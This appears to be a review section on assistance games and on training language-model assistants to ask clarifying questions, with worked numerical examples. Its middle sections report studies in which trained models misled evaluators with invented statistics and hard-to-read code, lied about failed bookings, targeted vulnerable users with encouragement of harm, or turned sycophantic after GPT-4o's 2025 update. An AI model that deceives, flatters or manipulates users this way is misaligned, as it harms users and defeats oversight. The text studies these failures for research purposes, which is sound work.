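During training, GPT-4o-mini plays a user whose goal is hidden from the assistant. Simulating every conversation to its end would take too much computation, so the program simulates only the next few turns. The reward has three terms. The first measures task success by comparing the final product with a reference solution, for example by running tests on the code. The second penalizes text that the user has to read or write, with λ setting the size of the penalty. The third is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging the conversation was.

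In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The untrained model immediately writes code that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user never asked for. CollabLLM first asks about the choices that the request left open. Some invented numbers show how the reward could favour asking:

| Reply | Average task success later | Length penalty | Judge's rating | Total |
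|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the code at once | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Ask first | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Judged without the future turns, neither reply has completed the task, and a judge of helpfulness alone preferred the one with code.

The training starts from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. At each turn of a simulated conversation, the program samples several replies and ranks them by MR. The model first learns either to imitate the best replies or, through direct preference optimization (DPO), to make the better reply in a pair more likely relative to the worse one. In the online versions, training continues on replies that the model generates as it learns. The table compares the online DPO version with the original model and with the same model prompted to ask questions.

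| Simulated task | Original | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: similarity to the target (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding: pass rate | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The trained model's task scores were 18.5% higher on average than the prompted model's, though the absolute gains were only two to four points. It also produced 13.3% fewer tokens per conversation. A judge rated its interactivity 46.3% higher, but this is less impressive because the training reward included a similar rating.

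The improvement seems to come from looking ahead. On the document task, the same reward without simulated future turns gave worse results, and performance generally improved as the program looked one, two and then three turns ahead. But the model also partly learned just to ask more often. In a separate question-answering test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model, and answered only 72% of clear questions directly, compared with 90%.

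Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people online to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each worked with one of the three assistants for at least eight turns. People who used CollabLLM reported 17.6% higher satisfaction and spent 10.4% less time than those who used the original model. About 57% of CollabLLM users rated their document 9 or higher out of 10, compared with 39% of those who used the original. One person complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and another complained that CollabLLM asked for information it already had.

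The participants rated their own documents, so their ratings measured approval of a whole conversation rather than success at the task. The time saved is better evidence that the assistant helped, since it can't save people time just by being agreeable.

### Users who do not yet know what they want

CollabLLM's simulated users know what they want from the first message, but real users often don't. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for an essay with a unique tone but cannot answer the question "What type of unique tone do you want?" The user realizes what would work only after rejecting one draft as too emotional and another as too distant.

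Their simulated user has a tree of wishes that runs from general to specific. "Includes an animal" might lead to "includes a pet", and then to "includes a cat". The user can ask only for wishes it has already discovered. It discovers the next one when a reply asks about that particular wish or contains an example of it, and several near misses can have the same effect. The reward for a reply is:

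reward = number of newly discovered wishes − length penalty, where the penalty is at most 1

A reply with three different story openings might reveal two wishes and lose 0.3 for length, for a reward of 1.7. A vague question about tone would get no reward. The table shows the discovery score, which measures how many wishes the user had discovered after five turns, excluding wishes that every model or no model uncovered. All the models started from Llama-3.1-8B.

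| Task | Original | CollabLLM | DiscoverLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 38.2% | 37.3% | 42.4% |
| Technical writing | 49.1% | 45.8% | 49.0% |
| Drawing | 45.6% | 43.0% | 51.6% |

CollabLLM did worse than the model it started from, because it mostly asked questions that these users could not answer. This is a case of misspecification, because CollabLLM was trained with one human model and tested on users who followed another. Kim and colleagues also tested their own assistant with CollabLLM's simulated user, and their assistant did at least as well as the alternatives.

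There is little evidence from real people. In a study with 75 writers, 84% of those using DiscoverLLM rated the interaction 8 or higher out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model (here Qwen3-8B) and 72% for a prompted version. With about 25 people in each group, the gap between 84% and 80% amounts to one person. Some participants felt that DiscoverLLM had anticipated their thoughts, while others found its options overwhelming.

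Kim and colleagues assume that the simulated user's wishes exist before the conversation starts, so the assistant can only reveal them. They acknowledge that real users may form their wishes during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over what they end up wanting. With such users, a reward for discovering new wishes would also reward the assistant for creating them.

### More approval, no more correctness

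Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured approval and task success separately. Their models either chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for their choice, or wrote programs to solve set problems. The researchers had the correct answers and full sets of tests but did not train the models on them. For the stories, they used one reward model trained to imitate people's judgements of such arguments and another trained on general ratings of chatbots. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest tests, because people checking code in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

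The researchers then had people judge whether the models' outputs were correct, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Correctness barely changed with training, but approval rose.

| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in human approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Errors in people's judgements | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
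| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models had learned to support wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models made fewer errors, and the remaining ones misled people far less. The researchers also tried to detect the errors with a probe of the model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but was little better than chance on their own models.

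In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported serious faults in this experiment. Their review, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but not for being true. When they ran the original setup themselves, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

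The researchers repaired the version with the general reward and switched to a newer model that could fit the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy remained close to chance.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people, the other story experiment, or the programming experiment. About 30% of the programming problems were cut short, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code. The human results still show that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained to sound right. But they are weak evidence about how often normal training produces such a model, because the model tested could not have answered most of the story questions correctly.

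### Learning which users to flatter

Paid annotators usually judge a model that knows nothing about them. A user's messages, by contrast, tell the model a lot about who will be rating it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model does with this information. (Carroll is also one of the critics of the Wen experiment.)

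Simulated users talked to a safety-trained Llama-3-8B model, and simulated feedback marked some conversations as especially good or bad. Training made replies like those in the good conversations more likely and replies like those in the bad ones less likely, and the cycle then repeated with the new model. The conversations covered therapy-style support, bookings, advice about risky choices, and politics.

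In the booking task, the tool failed, but the user could not see this. Users tended to react badly to news of an error, so the model learned to claim the booking had worked, or to suggest the trip was a bad idea anyway. In the therapy task, users wanted support for harmful behaviour and rewarded the model for giving it. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage them.

Most real people presumably would not reward such replies, so the researchers made only some of the simulated users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. They also gave the model background information about each user. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

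Suppose, for example, that 98% of users approve of honest advice 80% of the time and flattery 20% of the time. The other 2% approve of honest advice 30% of the time and flattery 90% of the time.

| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 79.0% |
| Flatters everyone | 21.4% |
| Flatters only the 2% | 80.2% |

Targeting earns the most approval of any policy, but it raises average approval by only 1.2 points, so a company that tracked the average would hardly notice it.

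Williams and colleagues tried several remedies:

- They mixed ordinary safety data into the training. Even when it made up 75% of the data, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests.
- They had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead steered users away from booking.
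- They varied the filter, for example by having it score harm from 1 to 5, or by using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. No version was clearly best.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original, probably because the tests did not contain the cues that triggered the behaviour.

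No real users took part, and the researchers had instructed the simulated ones to reward harm. The experiment therefore shows what training does if such users exist, but not how common they are or how easily a model could recognize them. (The realism of simulated users is a wider problem.)

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

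The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes, including changes to memory, had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept the model from flattering users too much. It said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards flattery. OpenAI published no experiment that removed one change at a time.

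OpenAI's checks failed much as the simulations would suggest. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model based on the users' reactions.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, from 2026, gives a formal account of how feedback training can produce this effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) starts from human preference data that slightly favour agreement with the user. A reward model learns this bias, and training then magnifies it. In the standard theory, the trained model's probability for a reply is:

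new probability ∝ old probability · exp(reward / k)

where k is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose that a model originally agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time, that agreement earns 0.5 more reward than correction, and that k is 0.25. The odds of agreement are then multiplied by e², or about 7.4, and the model agrees 76% of the time. The paper's remedy is to find the policy closest to the usual result that is no more sycophantic than the starting model. In this example, it would hold agreement at 30%. This requires some way to recognize sycophancy, which OpenAI's release process lacked.

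Feedback may not be the only cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes earlier evidence of sycophancy in models before any feedback training, although a later test did not find it in OpenAI's base models. The 30% in the example could come from something other than feedback.

### Would a better signal repair the problem?

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. On this view, the problem is that users are asked too early. Williams and colleagues take the opposing view that any imperfect source of feedback gives the model a reason to influence that source, whenever the feedback arrives.

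The strongest evidence for collecting ratings later comes from Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*. They argue that a user who rates advice immediately is predicting how well it will turn out, and the assistant has just influenced that prediction. Once the user has seen the outcome, the assistant can no longer get a better rating by raising false hopes. Their method therefore simulates the outcome of the user's decision and shows it to the evaluator before asking for a rating. During training, another language model played both the user and the evaluator.

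They tested the method on shopping advice. A user needs a product with a certain feature, such as an 8K screen, and only the assistant can see which products have it. The user's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 gets a utility of 0.8. In a study with 200 people, one group used an assistant trained on immediate ratings and the other used one trained on ratings made in simulated hindsight.

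| Assistant trained on | Immediate rating (out of 5) | Rating in hindsight | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The two assistants got almost the same immediate ratings, so thumbs-up data would not have distinguished them. The difference was large once people knew what they had bought.

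Hindsight helps here because the outcome soon becomes obvious. In the human study, though, people who didn't buy anything learned nothing further. If training worked the same way, an assistant could talk someone out of a good purchase without losing any reward, much as the booking assistant did in the Williams experiment. Harm from bad emotional advice might also take years to appear, or the user might never connect it with the assistant.

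Other long-term signals look less promising. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that users in OpenAI's trial preferred the sycophantic version and were more likely to return to it each day. A reward for daily return would therefore have favored that version too, as the thumbs data did. OpenAI treats returning as a sign of usefulness, and often it must be, but people can also come back because a chatbot flatters them.

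For some users, the appeal lasted long after the trial. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o altogether in February 2026, users protested, partly because they found its replacement cold (Fortune, 2026). About 0.1% of ChatGPT users were still using GPT-4o every day. Their loyalty does not show whether the model was good for them, and this is the problem with using approval as a measure, even when it lasts.

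Longer horizons could also make manipulation worse by giving the model more time to change the user. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. But the training was unstable at that length, so the result is weak evidence about what a model would learn under a better method.

Signals based on the task don't depend on the user's opinion, and they have the best record in these studies. CollabLLM improved on its tasks in simulation, and Wen and colleagues' models became more accurate when true correctness was the reward. In both cases, the researchers already had the right answer. A task signal can also be too weak. The model whose programs misled people was trained on real tests, but only on the two easiest. The most important factor seems to be whether the model can raise its score without improving the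 outcome, and a simple test can allow this as much as a hurried reader can.

An incentive to influence the rater always exists, as the opposing view holds, but training does not necessarily produce an assistant that acts on it. In the repaired story experiment, accuracy rose by 23 points even though the reward model had learned from the same kind of fallible human ratings as before. Once the evaluator could see the story, giving correct answers was apparently an easy way to be convincing. The risk is greatest when the user cannot check the answer or wants to hear something untrue. An assistance game would remove the reward for approval itself, but the assistant could still misread the user.

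## Assistants that keep the goal uncertain and ask

In an assistance game, the assistant must turn what a person says and does into probabilities over goals, then act well while several goals are still possible. Researchers have built such assistants in two ways. Some compute the probabilities afresh in each conversation, using numbers from a language model. Others are neural networks trained by playing the game many times in simulation.

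### Words and actions together

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, a system that infers a person's goal from their movements and instructions together. In its main test, a player and a robot move around a grid of locked doors and coloured keys. The player wants one of four gems, and the robot can help by fetching keys or unlocking doors. The player might ask, "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys on the grid.

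The human model assumes that the player has a joint plan in mind, which covers the robot's moves as well as the player's own. For each gem, a planning program works out what such a plan would look like, with cheaper moves more likely. The player follows the plan and sometimes says part of it aloud. To model the speech, CLIPS takes the important actions from the next stretch of the plan, picks a few at random and writes them as a formal command. A language model, given some examples of commands and matching sentences, then estimates how likely a person would be to express that command in the words the player used. The rest is Bayes' rule:

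P(goal, plan | evidence) ∝ P(goal, plan) · P(words | plan) · P(player's moves | plan)

The formula leaves out the robot's own moves because, if they counted as evidence, a robot that had stood still so far would infer that the player's plan did not need its help.

To see how the two kinds of evidence combine, suppose each gem is equally likely to be the player's goal at first, and the player then takes a few steps and asks for the red key.

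| Gem | Robot's part in the plan | Chance of these steps | Chance of these words | Steps only | Words only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Fetch red key 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 40% | 48% | 77% |
| Red | Fetch red key 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 10% | 48% | 19% |
| Blue | Fetch the blue key | 0.4 | 0.01 | 40% | 2% | 3% |
| Green | Nothing | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10% | 2% | 1% |

The steps alone leave yellow and blue tied, and the words alone leave yellow and red tied. Together they favour yellow, so the robot should fetch key 2.

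CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest expected remaining cost, averaged over the possible plans, so it can help sensibly even when the goal stays unclear. In one problem, the player asks the robot to unlock a red door when there are two red doors. CLIPS unlocks the one that leads to both the blue and the green gem.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with 100 people, who each judged 15 of the 30 problems. In this table, recall is the share of the best helping actions that each method selected.

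| | Probability given to the true goal | Recall | Correlation with people's goal judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 67% | 85% | – |
| CLIPS | 74% | 97% | 0.93 |
| Words only | 55% | 83% | 0.74 |
| Actions only | 31% | 40% | 0.15 |
| GPT-4V | 29% | 37% | 0.10 |

The typical participant's judgements correlated at 0.85 with the group average, so CLIPS matched that average more closely than most individuals did. GPT-4V, an early model that takes images as well as text, did worst, but it is too old for its result to be much evidence about current models.

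A second set of problems used a simulated household. A person puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant has to infer that three of each are needed. CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 63%, compared with 37% for inference from words alone.

CLIPS has two main limits. It checks every possible goal, which was practical with four gems or up to a dozen household tasks but would not be with open-ended requests. It also never asks questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left that for later work because their rule for choosing actions does not account for what the robot might learn from an action.

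### Which questions to ask

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) introduced GATE, in which GPT-4 interviews a person for up to five minutes and then predicts that person's judgements. The study had 388 participants and covered three topics: which articles they would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a form should accept. In most comparisons, interviews led to better predictions than prompts people wrote themselves, though not all the differences were statistically significant. People also found the interviews no more demanding than writing a prompt. One participant contradicted their own rule, writing that an address should end in .com or co.uk and then accepting one ending in .edu. In GATE, GPT-4 chooses the questions. OPEN (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates which question should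 reduce uncertainty about the person's preferences the most, and uses a language model to phrase it in ordinary English.

But reducing uncertainty is only useful if it changes what the assistant does. Suppose somebody asks who played Santa in the 1947 film *Miracle on 34th Street*, and the assistant can't tell whether they saw the black-and-white original or the colourised version. If both are equally likely, asking would gain a full bit of information, the most a yes-or-no question can provide, but it would waste the person's time because the actor is the same in both. In decision theory, the value of information is how much better the assistant can expect to do once it has the answer, and here that value is zero.

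### When to ask and when to act

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant around this quantity. Their method, REVOIR, needs no training. In the version for answering questions, it goes through these steps at each turn:

1. A language model proposes five interpretations of the request, keeping or dropping those from the previous turn.
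2. The model scores how well each interpretation fits the conversation, from 0 to 10. The program scales the scores so that they add up to 1, which gives each interpretation θₙ a weight wₙ.
3. The model drafts an answer a and estimates its quality under each interpretation, written G(a, θₙ), from 0 to 1.
4. The model drafts five questions. For each question and each interpretation, it plays the user and replies. The program then updates the weights, drafts a new answer and scores it.
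5. The program asks the best question if doing so has a higher expected value than answering now.

If the assistant's answer ends the conversation, the two values are:

V_act = Σ wₙ · G(a, θₙ) − cost of the answer

V_ask = Σ wₙ · V_act(after the reply expected under θₙ) − cost of the question and reply

The penalties represent the user's effort in reading and writing. In these tests, the penalty for a message is zero up to a word limit, then rises steadily to 1 at twice the limit.

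The rule applies to the request "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which doesn't give a year. Edmund Gwenn played the part in 1947 and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. Suppose the assistant gives the 1947 film a weight of 0.7 and the remake 0.3, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Suppose also that asking which film the user means takes 0.1 off the score and will get a clear reply.

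| What the assistant does | User means 1947 | User means 1994 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "Edmund Gwenn" | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Answers "Richard Attenborough" | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Asks, then answers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

The best immediate answer has an expected value of 0.70, so the assistant should ask. The information would add 0.30 to that value, so asking is worthwhile only if its burden is no more than 0.30. If the weight on the 1947 film were 0.95, answering at once would have an expected value of 0.95, and the assistant should not ask.

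The calculation changes if the user can correct a wrong answer. Suppose a correction also costs 0.1. There is a 30% chance that the assistant will need one, so answering "Edmund Gwenn" at once is now worth:

0.7 + 0.3 · (1 − 0.1) = 0.97

This works better than asking, because the user makes the extra effort only when the guess is wrong. But the example assumes that a wrong guess does no harm. If the harm to the user were more than about 0.23, asking would be better again. An assistant should therefore ask more readily before deleting files than before naming an actor.

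If the assistant's probabilities are exact and asking carries no penalty, an answer can never reduce its expected reward, because it can ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. REVOIR lacks this guarantee because its weights and scores are a language model's estimates.

REVOIR also looks only one question ahead. For example, a booking might need the right date and the right city, with two equally likely options for each. A guess succeeds 25% of the time, one answer raises this to 50%, and two raise it to 100%. If a successful booking earns a reward of 1 and each question carries a penalty of 0.3, asking both is worthwhile, because together they add 0.75 to the expected reward and subtract 0.6. But the first question alone adds only 0.25, so REVOIR would not ask it.

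### Ambiguous questions

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, with one language model playing the user and another scoring the final answers from 0 to 1. The user could correct the assistant's first answer in one setting but not in the other. The table gives the results for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. ReAct is a common way of prompting a model to write a short line of reasoning before each action.

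| Method | Questions, answer final | Score | Questions and corrections, user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Maximize information gain, minus costs | 2.0 | 0.526 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| REVOIR | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |

Here REVOIR asked fewer questions than ReAct, but ReAct's answers were slightly better. A model that saw the reference answer and paraphrased it scored only 0.619, so there was little room for the methods' scores to differ. With the larger models in the main experiment, REVOIR both asked fewer questions and scored higher than ReAct.

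REVOIR asked fewer questions when correction was possible, as it should. With the word limits used in the table, its questions fell from 1.9 to 1.0 per conversation, although corrections brought the total slightly above 1.9. With more generous limits, the total of questions and corrections also fell, for instance from 5.6 to 3.9. The method based on information gain did not adapt in this way, because its objective rewards certainty for its own sake.

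Ordinary reasoning did not produce the same judgement about when to ask. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini with ReAct at five levels of reasoning effort, it asked very few questions at any level above "low", and the extra effort improved its answers only slightly and inconsistently. They found a similar trend in other reasoning models and suggest that the models use the effort to improve the answer instead of checking whether they have understood the question. All the models were small, so the strongest current systems may behave differently.

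Asking less can sometimes work better. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored higher by answering directly, with some reasoning, than with any method that asked questions. Its answer about *Miracle on 34th Street* covered four versions of the story. The scoring did not penalize length, so an answer that covered every interpretation could score well whatever the user meant. In the worked example, if such an answer were worth 0.95 under both interpretations, it would be better than asking. This approach works for facts that fit in a list, but not for tasks like cooking breakfast, where it is impractical for the assistant to carry out every interpretation.

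The simulated user also seems to have been too strict. In a check with nine people, human verdicts matched the simulator's on 72 of 89 conversations, but people were satisfied with 10 of the 18 final answers that the simulator rejected. Real users might therefore make fewer corrections than the tests suggest. In another test, the simulated user sometimes dismissed questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess". REVOIR did not account for such replies, but it still had the best scores, or very nearly the best.

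### Making breakfast

The second test, ADAPT, puts the assistant in a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects. It has to prepare breakfast for one of 16 invented people whose preferences it can't see, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. The score is the share of relevant preferences that the result satisfies. REVOIR kept a separate probability for each of 16 possible preferences. The table compares its best version with the benchmark's original results. All the methods used Llama 3.1 70B.

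| Method | Familiar people | New people | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned to ask (ReflectionDPO) | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| Always ask | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR, no examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2 |
| REVOIR, with examples | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2 |
| Told the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

With examples, REVOIR satisfied 13 to 15 percentage points more preferences than the specially trained model and asked about a fifth as many questions. It did this even though it had to ask them all before it started cooking, while the other methods could ask along the way.

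The prompt included the full preferences of 12 of the people as examples, and each "familiar" person was one of those 12. The correct profile for a familiar person was therefore already in the prompt, so 56.0% is the fairer figure. The fine-tuned model had also trained on the familiar people, and REVOIR's lead over it was almost as large with new people.

The decision rule explains only part of the improvement. Another version of REVOIR used the same rule but kept six complete profiles of the user instead of separate preferences. Without examples, it satisfied only about 36% of preferences, no more than ReAct. With examples, it reached about 50%, still more than the fine-tuned model. Separate probabilities probably helped because a profile can be right about milk and wrong about drinks, and one score for the whole profile does not distinguish the two.

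Asking a question carried almost no penalty in this test, so REVOIR stopped after two questions because it estimated little benefit from a third. It is hard to tell whether that estimate was right, since even REVOIR's best version fell well short of an assistant that knew the preferences.

### Goals that change during the conversation

Most assistance games give the user one fixed goal. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change, and calls this an open-universe assistance game. In the paper's example, someone starts with "buy cake ingredients", narrows this to a vanilla cake for 12, and adds "no dairy" after the assistant asks a question. The shared reward is the number of current goals that the assistant has satisfied.

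Their method, GOOD, keeps several candidate sets of goals, written in ordinary language. After each exchange, a language model proposes new sets, removes unlikely ones and ranks the rest. One version of the ranking works like a tournament, in which the model compares two sets at a time and judges which is more likely given the conversation. The winner gains two points for wins, the loser gains two for losses, and a set's estimated strength is:

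strength = wins / (wins + losses)

Suppose "vanilla cake for 12, no dairy" beats both "vanilla cake for 12" and "chocolate cake", and "vanilla cake for 12" beats "chocolate cake". Their strengths are then 100%, 50% and 0%, respectively. The assistant acts on the sets whose strength is above a threshold and can ask further questions about the weaker ones.

A test on 30 multiple-choice questions measured ranking goals separately from generating them. When the list of candidates contained the correct goal, the tournament picked it every time, while asking a model for the most likely candidate worked 59% to 63% of the time. When the model had to generate the candidates itself, the tournament's accuracy fell to 33%, and no other method did much better. Bobu and colleagues raised this problem about robots whose list of possible goals leaves out the true one. REVOIR has it too, because it can only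 ask about interpretations that the language model has generated.

Ma and colleagues then compared GOOD with assistants that used the conversation, or a summary of it, without tracking goals. The simulated users wanted groceries, help from a household robot or computer code. In each area, at least one version of GOOD did the task at least as well as the other assistants, but it cost somewhat more per round. The evidence is modest because they tried several versions and another language model did the scoring. A small check with people produced much the same ranking.

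GOOD also scored far higher on interpretability, but this was nearly guaranteed. The score measured whether a reader could trace each action to a stated belief about the user's goals, and the other assistants didn't state any. The list of goals could still be useful, because a user could read it and correct a mistake before the assistant acts.

Training an assistant on this game's reward could go wrong in the same way as training on DiscoverLLM's reward for new wishes, because the assistant could earn more reward by giving the user extra goals that are easy to satisfy. Ma and colleagues did not train on the game's reward.

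### Learning to help by playing

All these systems reason during the interaction, with a handful of candidate goals. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained an assistant in advance for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. They used a version of the block-building game Minecraft in which a player can see the blueprint of a house but the assistant can't. The space holds 1,100 blocks (11 × 10 × 10), each of which can be one of ten types, including air. Both players earn 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 for each wrong one. They can't chat, so the assistant learns about the house only from what the player builds and breaks.

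Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts an agent's behaviour directly from the rewards it receives. The resulting assistant did nothing useful. Early in training, most of its guesses about the house are wrong. If 30% are right, each block it places earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so it learns to stop building before it has learned to predict the house. The shared reward also adds noise, because it depends partly on what the player does. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks and encouraging correct placement helped a little, but they warn that an assistant rewarded this way could gain by preventing the player from acting.

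Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero's search requires the result and reward of each move, but here both depend on the hidden blueprint. So AssistanceZero trains a network with two extra outputs. One gives the probability of each block type at every position in the finished house, and the other predicts the player's next action. The search uses these predictions to compare the assistant's possible actions. During training, the true blueprint is available after each game, so the network can learn to predict houses even from games in which the assistant built nothing.

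The table shows how each assistant did with a simulated player in 1,000 games with new houses. An action is the player placing or breaking a block.

| Assistant | Player's actions | House completed | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 71% | – |
| PPO | 203 | 72% | 0% |
| PPO with changed rewards | 191 | 74% | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 80% | 27% |

AssistanceZero did equally well when the researchers switched off the search after training, so the improvement did not come from extra computation during the game.

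The simulated player matters as much as the algorithm. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models, using recordings of five people playing 18 games. Models that only maximized reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted well but built too slowly. A combination of imitation and planning predicted people's actions almost as well as imitation alone and built at about the same speed as people. Assistants trained with the reward-maximizing players generally did worst when paired with the other models. This matches the theory's prediction that a misspecified human model leads to a worse assistant, in a game far too large to solve exactly.

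Sixteen people each built a house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. Players especially liked how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, and when the player broke a single block, it removed the rest of the extra layer.

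This is one of the few studies to test an assistance game with real people and an objective measure of success. But it provides no direct evidence about language, and it did not include an assistant trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that assistance games are meant to replace. The researchers thought that method would be hard to apply because it is unclear how someone could judge a single step to the left.

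For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose treating each chat message as an action. The hidden goal would be a written description of a task, and a language model would play the user who has that task. Afterward, another model that can see the description would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For coding, the goal could be a set of tests, some hidden from the simulated user. The assistant would then gain nothing by fooling the simulated user unless it also fooled the judge or passed the hidden tests. CollabLLM's training is already close to this, though its reward includes a rating of how engaging the conversation was.

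The human model may be the hardest part to carry over. In Minecraft, the researchers knew which house each recorded player was trying to build, so they could learn how people with a given goal behave. Recorded chats are plentiful, but they rarely include a full statement of what the user wanted.

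## How these setups are measured, and what the measures miss

Researchers who have a full statement of what the user wanted can check an agent's estimate against it. Without that statement, they must rely on another program, a judge or the user's opinion. The same agent can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Distance, choices and regret

An obvious measure is the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true weights. But a shorter distance does not always mean better choices. Suppose a traveller's true weights are 1 on comfort and −0.5 on price. Flight A scores 0.9 on both features, while flight B scores 0.4 on comfort and 0 on price. To this traveller, A is worth 0.45 and B is worth 0.40.

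| Estimated weights | Distance from the true weights | Value of A | Value of B | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.25) | 0.56 | 0.225 | 0.20 | A (right) |
| (1, −0.6) | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.40 | B (wrong) |

The first estimate is half the true weights, so it ranks every possible flight correctly even though it is much further from them. In a more extreme case, the weights (0.05, −0.025) and (−0.05, 0.025) are only 0.11 apart but rank all flights in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate make the same objection to this distance for reward functions in general.

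It helps to divide each set of weights by its length before comparing them. The three distances then become 0, 0.08 and the maximum of 2. In tasks with several steps, the measure must also ignore reward changes that don't affect behaviour, such as potential shaping. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC that does this. In the paper's experiments, EPIC predicted how well agents trained on a learned reward would do, even in new environments.

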